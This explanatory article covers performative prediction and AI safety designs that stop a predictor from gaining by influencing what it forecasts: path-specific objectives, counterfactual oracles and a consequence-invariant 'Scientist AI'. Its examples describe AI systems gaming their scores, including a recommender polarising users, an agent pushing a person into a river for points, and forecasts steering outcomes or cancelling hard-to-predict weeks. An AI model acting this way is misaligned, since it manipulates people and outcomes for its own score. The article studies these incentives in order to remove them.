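# How forecasts shape a predictor's later training data when influence is cut only within each episode

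## Forecasts, episodes and retraining

A predictor is a system trained to forecast what will happen or estimate how likely an outcome is. Banks use predictors to estimate which borrowers will default, and navigation services use them to estimate how long each route will take. People act on these estimates, which sometimes changes what happens. When developers retrain the predictor on newer records, those records include the change. Developers can train a predictor so that it gains nothing from altering the outcome it is currently forecasting, but this month's forecasts still shape the records used to train next month's model. Performative prediction, a young branch of machine learning, studies what happens as this feedback loop repeats. Researchers in AI safety also study the loop, by asking what a training process rewards.

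Training starts from past cases. Each case pairs information available beforehand, such as a borrower's income and payment history, with the outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. The training procedure measures the mismatch between the model's output and each outcome as a number called the loss, and adjusts the model to make the average loss as low as possible. The developers then deploy the model, using it on new cases. This approach assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that the usual mathematical formulation treats the source of the data as fixed, whatever the model predicts.

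In some subjects, forecasts don't affect what they predict. Predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit, as the sociologist Robert Merton remarked. But predictions about people can change what they do.

### Forecasts that change their outcomes

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated the point with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent and keeps a large part of its resources liquid. A rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Some depositors believe the rumour and queue to withdraw their savings, which alarms others. Within two days the rumour has ruined a bank that would otherwise have survived for years.

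A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. The navigation service predicts that a small cross-country road will be fastest. So many drivers then take that road that it jams and is no longer the fastest.

One explanation for why the two cases go in opposite directions is that people respond to each other differently in each. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the economist Palacio-Vera (2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers choosing a road are hermits because each wants the road that the others avoid.

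Social scientists worried about such forecasts long before machine learning. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account, his reason was that any forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity that upset the outcome. Merton's essay twenty years later named the self-fulfilling case and mentioned the self-defeating one only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists other names for the idea, including "Oedipus effect" and "bootstrapped induction".

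In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, and Herbert Simon, writing on election forecasts, gave a formal reply to Morgenstern's pessimism. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which cannot change events, from a public one, which may. If publishing the forecast P leads to the outcome R(P), the forecast comes true when R(P) = P. Take a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response R is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point comes true when published.

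So a correct public forecast exists under mild conditions, but finding it is harder. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know R, and therefore also how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never learn either. The developers of a predictor are usually in the same position, but they can retrain the model on new data, deploy it again, and repeat. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls this the one way to cope that is always available. Retraining does not require knowing R, but whether it ever arrives at a forecast that comes true depends on how strongly people respond.

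### A market with a weekly forecast

Imagine a town market that publishes, at the start of each week, a forecast of how many visitors will come. In weeks without a forecast, 10 thousand people come on average. When there is a forecast, the traders read it. A high figure persuades them to bring more stock, and a better stocked market attracts more people. With everything counted in thousands, the rule is

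average visitors = s + b × forecast.

The stable signal, s, is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the forecast. The feedback strength, b, is how far the average outcome moves when the published forecast moves by one unit. In this market s = 10 and b = 0.5, so raising the forecast by a thousand visitors brings five hundred more on average.

The rule is a simplified version of Hardt's model, in which the average outcome is a stable part plus the deployed prediction multiplied by a feedback coefficient. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch each video. The stable part is something like the quality of the video, and the feedback arises because the platform displays videos with high predicted watch time more prominently. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, built a toy world with the same structure and 26 fictional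 companies. Each company earns 70% of what it would have earned without a published prediction, plus 60% of the published prediction. If a company would have made 100 and the published prediction is 100, it makes 130.

The market example is simplified in several ways. The forecast is a single number that takes no account of weather or season, and the response to it is linear. A forecast of 10 also draws the same average crowd whatever the market published in earlier weeks, though real traders might well remember a forecast that left them with unsold stock. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also assume that earlier forecasts have no effect in their general framework, where the market's rule becomes a distribution map, a function from a deployed model to the distribution of data that its deployment produces.

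The first predictor is trained on records from weeks when the market published no forecast, and the average count in them is 10. If the loss is the squared difference between forecast and count, the single number with the lowest average loss is the average count, so the predictor's first forecast is 10. The market publishes it, and the average attendance becomes 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15.

The forecast missed by 5 thousand, though nothing went wrong in training. Ten thousand was the right answer for the weeks in the records, when no forecast was published. The usual labels don't fit this case well. A higher forecast brings a bigger crowd, as in a self-fulfilling prophecy, but this forecast was wrong because people heard it, which is how Merton described a suicidal prophecy. The sign and size of b describe the effect better. If b were −0.5, as might happen if people stayed away from a market they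 expected to be crowded, attendance after the same forecast of 10 thousand would have been 5 thousand.

### Episodes and training rounds

An episode is one forecast and the outcome used to score it in training. In the market, an episode lasts a week. The forecast is posted at the start, the count comes in at the end, and the difference between them determines the score. Training gives credit only within the episode, so nothing that happens in later weeks can change that score.

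That last condition needs checking in any real system. The philosopher Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes the unit that designers naturally call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot, from the span of consequences to which training responds. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, the second kind of episode can be at most six months long, because later consequences cannot have influenced how the model was adjusted. It may be far shorter, but a designer cannot make it shorter just by calling a day or a week an episode. A week at the market is an episode in the second sense only if the training procedure ignores how this week's forecast affects next week's score.

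A training round is longer than an episode and consists of one cycle of training on collected data, publishing forecasts and collecting new data. Suppose the market's developers retrain the predictor once a season and publish the same forecast every week until the next retraining. Each round then contains about a dozen episodes, and the figures 10 and 15 are averages over many weeks, which smooth out the effects of rain and holidays.

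### Influence and incentive

Influence here means any causal effect of a forecast. An incentive exists when that effect would improve the score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) also defines incentives by what would raise performance, and adds that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because its capacity or data are too limited, or by chance. The definition therefore does not assume that the system wants anything.

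The market example shows that a forecast can influence the crowd without the predictor having an incentive to do so. The forecast of 10 thousand drew 5 thousand extra visitors, which made the score worse. If the predictor had forecast 30 thousand, its influence would have improved the score by raising the crowd from 10 thousand to 25 thousand and reducing the error from 20 thousand to 5 thousand. A training procedure that gives credit for this improvement creates an incentive to move the crowd. A within-episode cut is a training rule under which a forecast's effect on its own outcome cannot improve its score.

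In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose one way to remove a system's incentive to influence a chosen quantity. They caution that the trained system may still affect that quantity systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish a system with no incentive to change human preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

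Causal diagrams make these distinctions easier to track. Each quantity gets a box, and an arrow from one box to another means that the first directly affects the second. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, namely that there is no direct effect. A chain of arrows pointing the same way is a directed path, and a change at its start can affect the quantity at its end. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the quality of their schooling and therefore their grade. No arrow leads from gender to the grade, because the example assumes that gender makes no difference to it.

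Everitt and colleagues study incentives by marking two kinds of box in a diagram, the system's decision and the score that training is meant to raise. Their second example is a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect the clicks, which are the score. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that quantity to the score. Here a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks, so the system might score better by showing polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. The diagram alone doesn't show whether it would, because that depends on the numbers, as it did with the forecasts of 10 and 30.

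### Two rounds in one diagram

These diagrams allow no loops. To draw a predictor that learns from the results of its own forecasts, one has to unroll the loop in time and give each round its own boxes. For two rounds of the market the main path is

first forecast → first outcome → recorded data → next model → next forecast → next outcome.

| Arrow | What happens at the market | Where the arrow runs |
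|---|---|---|
| First forecast → first outcome | Traders read "10", bring more stock, and 15 thousand people come | Within the first episode |
| First outcome → recorded data | The market enters its counts in the records | Towards the next round |
| Recorded data → next model | The developers fit a new model to the records | Towards the next round |
| Next model → next forecast | The new model produces a figure, and the market publishes it | Into the next round |
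| Next forecast → next outcome | Traders read the new figure and adjust their stock | Within the next episode |

The boxes for the stable signal and the two scores are beside this path. The stable signal has an arrow to each outcome, since 10 thousand people would come in each round whatever the forecast. Each episode's score has an arrow from that episode's forecast and another from its outcome. The first score has no arrow from anything that happens after the first week's count.

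A within-episode cut deals with the arrow from forecast to outcome, but it changes only how training calculates the score. Traders can still read the forecast, so the arrow remains in the market itself, where it is the first link in the path to the next round. Cross-episode influence, the effect of published forecasts on the data used in later rounds, follows that whole path.

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own outputs. They contrast it with changes that would have happened anyway. A crash predictor trained on summer driving will encounter snowy roads in winter, whatever it predicts. But a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions prevents some of the crashes it predicts, and so alters its own later data. Such a shift can be welcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that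 predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can intervene. If a district does this well, many of the students it rated least likely to graduate will do so.

At the market, the shift is the rise in attendance from 10 thousand to 15 thousand. The counts don't distinguish the 10 thousand people who would have come anyway from the 5 thousand the forecast drew. Unless the developers also recorded what the market published and use that record, all 15 thousand look like ordinary demand. After the season, the developers retrain the predictor on the new counts. What will it forecast now, and how many people will come when the market publishes that figure?

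## What a within-episode cut removes and what it leaves

The retrained predictor forecasts 15 thousand visitors because that is the average count in its new records. The market publishes that figure, the traders bring more stock than they did last season, and an average of 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5 thousand people come. The forecast is too low again, this time by 2.5 thousand.

The predictor had no incentive to draw a bigger crowd in either season. The developers fitted it to counts from weeks that were already over, so its choice of forecast could not change those counts. Training on past records is therefore already a within-episode cut, but attendance still rose from 10 thousand to 17.5 thousand.

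A predictor can, however, get credit for its influence when developers score it on forecasts that people have read. Suppose the market's developers published different figures for several weeks each and kept the one with the smallest average error. They would settle on 20, since publishing 20 brings 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 thousand people. That forecast would be accurate because it attracted 10 thousand extra visitors. To avoid giving the predictor credit for attracting them, developers can score forecasts against an outcome the forecasts did not affect, score only forecasts that nobody sees, or train on a fixed dataset that excludes the results of deployment.

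### Scoring against a default outcome

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if designers would struggle to specify which of its states are good and a system could easily do harm by influencing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example. The price of an asset can be another, because deliberately moving it may count as market manipulation. For the town market, we assume that attendance is delicate.

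A path-specific objective gives a system credit for only some of the effects of its actions. It builds on a definition by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which compares the action under test with a default action. The path-specific effect is how much the score changes when the tested action replaces the default but can affect the score only along chosen arrows of the causal diagram. Everything off those arrows keeps the value it would have had under the default.

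A forecast affects its score at the market by two paths. The scoring rule compares the forecast with the count, which is a direct path, and the forecast also changes the count. The path-specific objective keeps the direct path and drops the one through attendance. In practice the developers:

1. choose a default action, such as publishing no forecast;
2. estimate the attendance that would follow the default, here 10 thousand;
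3. score every candidate forecast against that estimate instead of the real count.

A forecast of 30 thousand then has an error of 20 thousand, and the crowd it would draw does not reduce that error. The best forecast is 10 thousand, whatever the value of b.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an objective creates no incentive to control the delicate variable. Their diagram covers a system that acts repeatedly. From the present step onwards, they remove every arrow into the delicate variable from the system's actions and from the other parts of the world those actions can affect. This leaves no directed path from an action through the delicate variable to the score. If the substitute value depends on the action under test, even indirectly, the incentive returns.

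They suggest three ways to estimate that value, which give different answers in the market's second season.

| Estimate | What replaces the real attendance | Value in the second season |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A simulation of what would happen if the system followed a trusted default policy | 10 thousand, if the policy is to publish nothing |
| State baseline | A rule for how attendance usually changes | 15 thousand, if the rule is "same as last season" |
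| Fixed state | The current attendance, held constant | 15 thousand |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. They offer the other baselines as heuristics for developers who don't have one. Experiments can supply the missing value when effects take a single step, so the market could find its figure of 10 thousand by leaving the forecast out for a few weeks. They generally can't when effects run over several steps.

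The two estimates of 15 thousand already include the 5 thousand people whom the first forecast attracted. A path-specific objective removes the effect of the forecast it is scoring but keeps the effects of earlier forecasts. Even the policy baseline starts its simulation from the present state of the world. It gives 10 thousand here only because attendance at this market doesn't depend on what the market published in earlier weeks. If last season's crowds had led traders to rent more stalls, the simulated market would include those stalls.

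One of Farquhar and colleagues' test environments shows the same behaviour on a small scale. An agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice-cream cone by a long path and 10 points for reaching it by a short one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. The researchers then gave this agent a one in ten chance of acting at random at each step. When a random action happened to push the person into the river, the agent took the short path. They consider this desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to the world as it finds it. A retrained predictor likewise adapts to a crowd that its predecessor enlarged.

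The objective changes only the scoring, so all five arrows of the two-round diagram remain in the market. Whether that is acceptable depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A delicate variable is stable if side effects that the system has no incentive to produce are unlikely to be bad. They compare this with software that makes users type out a full command before deleting a project, which prevents accidents but does nothing to stop an intruder. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable because most people can think critically despite influences from many directions. But if the content that a user finds most interesting also radicalises them, a recommender with no incentive to change anyone's beliefs will still do harm. They see no general way to prove that a variable is stable, though one bad case is enough to show that it isn't. In their recommendation experiment,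 even random recommendations shifted users' preferences.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees

The counterfactual oracle takes its default outcome from the real world instead of estimating it. An oracle in this sense is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke, whose toy world of 26 companies resembles the market, designed one that works as follows:

1. The oracle produces its answer.
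2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure.
3. If the answer is hidden, an automated system stores it, waits for the outcome, compares the two and assigns a score.
4. If the answer is not hidden, the oracle gets zero whatever happens, and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and I equals 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, meaning its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected outcome. Since only hidden answers count, and a hidden answer can't affect the outcome, the best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. For the market, that is 10 thousand.

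*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows which arrows this removes. When people read the answer, the score is always zero, so no arrow leads to the score from the answer or the outcome. When the answer is scored, nobody reads it, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the outcome and the means to do so at once. This design removes arrows from both the world and the scoring, whereas a path-specific objective changes only the scoring. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the system's planning model. People can then read every real answer, but the result is only as good as that model.

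Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network on their 26 companies, using only hidden episodes. Its error fell to zero in hidden episodes but not in public ones, because the published forecasts raised the companies' profits. At the market, the same training would produce a forecast of 10 thousand people every season, and 15 thousand would come whenever it was published.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that nobody reads it, and anyone who reads it makes that assumption false. This is a good objection if the reader is a trader who needs to know how many people will come this week to decide how much stock to bring. It is weaker if the answer is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating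 predictions. They need to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer, and a hidden episode provides that information.

The design is closer to ordinary machine learning than its name suggests. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that an "erasure" means that the episode has become a training example. It matters that the correct answers come from a process the oracle cannot influence, that training never stops, and that a random draw picks the training examples after the oracle has answered. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the random draw in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Since the system cannot tell in advance which cases will become training examples, good behaviour on those cases should carry over to the rest. For the market, this reasoning applies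 to what the predictor sees before it makes a forecast, but not to what happens afterwards, when a hidden forecast leaves the crowd at 10 thousand and a published one raises it to 15 thousand.

Wei Dai first argued that self-confirming predictions could not arise under these conditions, then partly withdrew the claim. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the "correct answer" comes from a physical process, which a capable enough system might find a way to affect. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not favour a system that did this. Wei Dai accepted that the remaining worry was what the trained system ends up pursuing, but thought this was harder to settle than it had seemed.

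A simpler problem can arise without such a capable system, because hiding this week's forecast does not hide last week's. Armstrong and O'Rorke describe a version of this when they warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. If people read the second answer, the first oracle will be predicting a world that the second has influenced. Earlier answers to other questions can also influence the world an oracle is predicting.

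Suppose we change the market's original rule so that people who come in busy weeks form a habit of coming. For each thousand people in the published forecasts of recent weeks, 200 more come in a later week, even if that week's forecast is hidden. After a season of forecasts of 10 thousand, a hidden week draws 12 thousand people. The developers train on the hidden weeks, as the design requires. The next season's forecast then rises to 12 thousand, even though nobody saw the forecasts scored in training and the predictor got no credit for creating the habit.

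The first arrow in the two-round diagram is therefore absent in hidden weeks. If the developers train only on those weeks, no forecast affects the records by changing its own week's count. The arrow remains in published weeks, and a forecast published then can still affect a later hidden week through anything that outlasts the week of publication.

### Training on a fixed dataset

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that is never scored on its deployed forecasts, whether hidden or published. The predictor is part of a design called Scientist AI and estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad prior on the data. The dataset stays fixed throughout the training run.

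The main requirement is a ban on "consequence-dependent training signals". Nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences have happened or someone only predicts or wants them. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. Less obviously, it also rules out saving several versions of a model and keeping the one that made the smallest errors after deployment. The market developers who tried out figures and settled on 20 would have broken the ban.

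The predictor may still learn what its forecasts do. To allow this, Bengio and colleagues borrow a distinction from causal reasoning and treat a deployed forecast as an intervention rather than an observation. Someone who finds an old poster forecasting 20 thousand visitors can infer that the market was probably popular at the time. Someone who chooses to print that forecast on this week's poster can expect a larger crowd but learns nothing about the past. The predictor must likewise treat its own deployed forecasts as changes that can affect the future but give no evidence about the past, and no training signal may flow back from those effects.

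A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish by looking for a forecast that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it. For the market, that forecast is 20. With a predictor that modelled the traders accurately, the market could publish 20 in the first season and draw 20 thousand people. That is a bigger effect than ordinary retraining has had after two seasons, so removing the incentive has not reduced the influence.

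Some questions have several forecasts that would come true if announced, and the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, where a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would prove correct once announced. Heitzig would rather avoid the choice, and proposes reporting a range of probabilities set by a rule fixed in advance.

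#### Shuffled futures

Bengio and colleagues also give the idea behind the ban a mathematical form. Take all the possible worlds that the predictor's prior allows. A consequence shuffle pairs each world with another that has the same past, in such a way that the prior probabilities don't change. Reversing the result of every future fair coin toss is one such shuffle. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle σ,

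Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where σx and σy are the shuffled versions of the condition x and the event y. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives Q and the shuffled predictor σQ the same loss. For the training process as a whole, the chance of moving from one predictor to another must be the same after shuffling both.

An objective that favoured a predictor because deploying it tended to bring about heads would fail this test, since swapping heads and tails would reverse its preference. The Bayesian posterior passes because it depends only on the prior and past data, so shuffling the future doesn't change it. Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to training instead of to every intermediate predictor, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. They concede that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact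 relationship to the plain-language ban is still unresolved.

Their main illustration is a random walk. A point moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the chance the predictor publishes, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast within those limits is accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. A predictor could keep the point near 5 while making perfectly accurate forecasts, by publishing 3/4 whenever the point is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right.

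Consequence-invariance rules out steering the walk towards 5, as a comparison with the walk's mirror image shows. Let b(z) be the published chance of a step to the right from position z, minus 1/2 (this b is unrelated to the market's feedback strength). A consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy b(−z) = −b(z), so any push to the right at 3 must come with an equal push to the left at −3, whereas steering towards 5 requires a push to the right at both positions.

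The protection still allows a predictor to steer the point towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image and always pushing the point back there satisfies the equation. The protection also depends on how many shuffles turn the target into a different event that the predictor's language can express. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. It matters outside toy examples, where an event such as a crowd of 20 thousand at a town market may have no obvious mirror image.

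#### What the guarantee covers

The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The scaffold filters each answer for safety before releasing it. A predictor is dangerous if its filtered answers still raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with releasing no answers. The bound is the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with similar loss, and the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, but neither can be computed directly in practice.

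Their argument applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, a filter that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies might cause serious harm only if it missed 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The rise in attendance at the market required no coordinated errors, only an honest forecast of 10 thousand based on accurate records.

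The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or several predictors affecting one another. It assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the result. It applies to one training run on one dataset, so it does not limit how much the data can change from one run to the next.

Bengio and colleagues bar the consequences of deployment from entering the current run. If someone observes those consequences later, they may enter only a subsequent run, as "ordinary contextualized observations in a future enlarged dataset". "Contextualized" means that each record is marked as either a direct observation or a claim by a named source. A count of 15 thousand visitors is a direct observation, so it qualifies. The underlying causal model likewise assumes that a run's own forecasts did not cause its training data, but makes no such assumption about forecasts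 from earlier runs.

All five arrows in the two-round diagram therefore remain. The current run ignores the effects of its forecasts, but the next run may learn from those effects. If the records show what the market published, the next run may also learn to account for them.

### Four ways a forecast reaches later data

At the market, a forecast affects later data by changing the outcome that the market records. The two-round diagram shows this route, which produced the count of 15 thousand. Forecasts can also change lasting conditions, determine which cases people record, or enter the records themselves. Each of these other routes would need another arrow in the diagram.

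*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) makes similar distinctions for automated decisions such as lending. It sorts feedback loops into five kinds by what a decision affects: the outcome, the person, the person's recorded features, who turns up to be assessed, or the data used to retrain the model. It lists one paper on outcome loops and five on loops through the retraining data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which applies the same classification to 27 papers, lists three on outcome loops and six on retraining loops. Researchers in this literature, much of which concerns fairness, had studied outcome loops less than retraining loops.

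Lasting conditions matter because they affect outcomes even when the forecast plays no direct part. After a few busy weeks, traders may rent extra stalls for the year, and the better stocked market may then draw 12 thousand people even in a week without a forecast. The stable signal s, supposedly independent of the forecast, would then have risen from 10 to 12. Similarly, if a bank refuses a business a loan, the business may shrink and look like a worse risk when it applies again. In a diagram, new arrows would run from the first forecast to these conditions and from the conditions to the next outcome. This path does not pass through the recorded data, so cleaning the old records would not remove it.

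When people use forecasts to choose whether to act, the forecasts affect which cases are recorded. Suppose the market's predictor takes account of the weather, and attendance would be 6,000 in a wet week and 14,000 in a dry one, whatever the forecast. Half the weeks are wet. The organisers cancel the market whenever the forecast is below 8,000, so their records contain only dry weeks and show an average attendance of 14,000. The average would be 10,000 if the market ran every week. Cutting the influence of forecasts on attendance would not change these records, because the forecasts changed nobody's decision to visit an open market. Similarly, a bank that never lends to applicants with poor forecasts never finds out which of them would have repaid.

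Hidden forecasts help with this only if someone acts without seeing them. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns something useful from the hidden episodes only if doctors test the treatment in them. Missing cases can even bring an incentive back within the episode. If developers average the score over recorded weeks only, and wet weeks are harder to predict, a predictor can improve its average by forecasting attendance in wet weeks low enough that those weeks are cancelled. A path-specific objective that protected attendance, but not the decision to open, would not remove this incentive.

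A forecast can also enter the records directly. Suppose the market clerk loses the count in one week out of five and writes down the published forecast instead. In the first season the real counts average 15 thousand and the forecast is 10 thousand, so the recorded average is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 14 thousand. The next model then learns partly from its predecessor's output, without any change in what the visitors did. Something similar happens when text written by a language model ends up in a later model's training data.

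Recording forecasts does no harm if they are labelled as forecasts, and a separate column of them can even help the next model. The clerk's mistake was to enter a forecast where a count belonged. Bengio and colleagues require such labels. Their dataset would store "the market forecast 10 thousand" as a claim by a named source and a count as a measurement. They accept that the labelling will sometimes be wrong. A forecast mislabelled as a measurement would be treated as evidence about the crowd.

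## Performative stability as the end point of repeated retraining

The market's third forecast is 17.5 thousand visitors, the average count from its second season. With that forecast, 10 + 0.5 × 17.5 = 18.75 thousand people attend, and this becomes the fourth forecast. Every forecast so far has been too low, but the error halves each season, from 5 thousand to 2.5 thousand to 1.25 thousand, and the forecasts approach 20 thousand. A forecast of 20 thousand would match the attendance, so retraining would not change it.

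Trying several figures and keeping the most accurate also led to 20, but that method rewarded forecasts for drawing a crowd. Retraining on past records does not reward this, but in this market it also reaches 20, though more slowly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, derives conditions under which retraining settles in this way.

### Retraining as a repeated step

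Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and write them as θ. The market's predictor has a single parameter, its forecast. The distribution map assigns each θ a distribution of data, D(θ). For the market, D(10) is the distribution of weekly counts around 15 thousand, and D(20) is the distribution around 20 thousand.

One model can produce the data on which developers score another. The decoupled risk, DPR(θ, φ), is the average loss of model φ on data from D(θ). With squared error, the market's decoupled risk is

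DPR(θ, φ) = (10 + 0.5θ − φ)² + v,

where v is the week-to-week variance of the counts, which no single forecast can remove. In the first season the market published 10. On that season's counts a forecast of 10 has a loss of 25 + v, while a forecast of 15 has a loss of only v.

In each round of repeated risk minimization, the developers deploy θₜ, collect data from D(θₜ), and choose as θₜ₊₁ the φ that minimizes DPR(θₜ, φ). A model is performatively stable if deploying it and retraining on the resulting data returns the same model, which means that no other model has a lower loss on that data.

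The developers vary φ while θₜ stays fixed. No choice of φ can change the records, so the procedure already cuts influence within each episode. Developers who fit a new model to the latest public records each round are doing repeated risk minimization, even if they don't think of it that way.

Other ways of cutting the influence can lead to the same retraining procedure with different data. A path-specific objective that uses "same as last season" as its default outcome reproduces the market's sequence exactly. A counterfactual oracle's forecast stays at 10 thousand in the original market. In a market where published forecasts create a habit of coming, its forecasts are 10, 12, 12.4 and 12.48 thousand, approaching 12.5 thousand. A predictor that also learns from a record of what the market published can depart from the procedure.

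Developers can check stability without knowing the distribution map by collecting data under the current model, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether it does any better on them than the current one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never contradict it. When the forecast is 20, each new season's data match it, although half the visitors come because of the forecast. A stable model need not be performatively optimal, since another model might have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce.

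### How feedback strength changes the result

For any feedback strength, the market's retraining rule is

next forecast = s + b × last forecast.

A stable forecast F must satisfy F = s + bF, so F = s / (1 − b) unless b equals 1. Subtracting this equation from the one for retraining shows that each retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and F by b, so after t retrainings the gap is bᵗ times its original size.

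| Feedback strength b | Forecasts, in thousands | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | They approach 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.39 | They approach 100 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | They grow without limit |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | They approach 6.67 from alternating sides |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | They alternate forever |

Raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the stable forecast five times as large and much slower to reach. The forecast comes within a thousand of its limit after 4 retrainings at b = 0.5, but takes 43 at b = 0.9, which is more than ten years at four seasons a year. For most of that time, the developers would see what looked like a steadily growing market.

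At b = 1, every forecast is 10 thousand too low, however high it is. No stable forecast exists, because F = 10 + F has no solution. At b = −1, the stable forecast is 5, and a market that started there would stay there. From any other starting point, retraining never reaches 5, because each new forecast misses by as much as the last one did, in the opposite direction. The argument that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon made in the 1950s guarantees only that a self-consistent forecast exists, not that retraining will reach it.

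Hardt proves that in a linear model like this one, retraining converges if b lies strictly between −1 and 1, and otherwise only if it starts at the stable point. For stronger positive feedback, a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence, though to a different point. Hardt also shows that developers can find the stable point without waiting for retraining to converge, because they can calculate the feedback strength b from three successive forecasts. The market's forecasts rose by 5 thousand and then by 2.5 thousand, so b = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The stable signal is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the stable forecast is 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. This calculation assumes that nothing else changed. If the town had also grown during those two seasons, it would give the wrong b.

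In Hardt's analysis, the stable signal and the feedback strength can differ from case to case, and the feedback can then exaggerate existing differences. Suppose that without a forecast, 6 thousand people come in wet weeks and 14 thousand in dry ones, and that the feedback strength b is 0.2 in wet weeks and 0.6 in dry ones. A predictor that accounts for the weather ends up forecasting 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 thousand for wet weeks and 14 / 0.4 = 35 thousand for dry ones. Dry weeks then draw more than four times as many people as wet weeks, up from a little over twice as many without a forecast.

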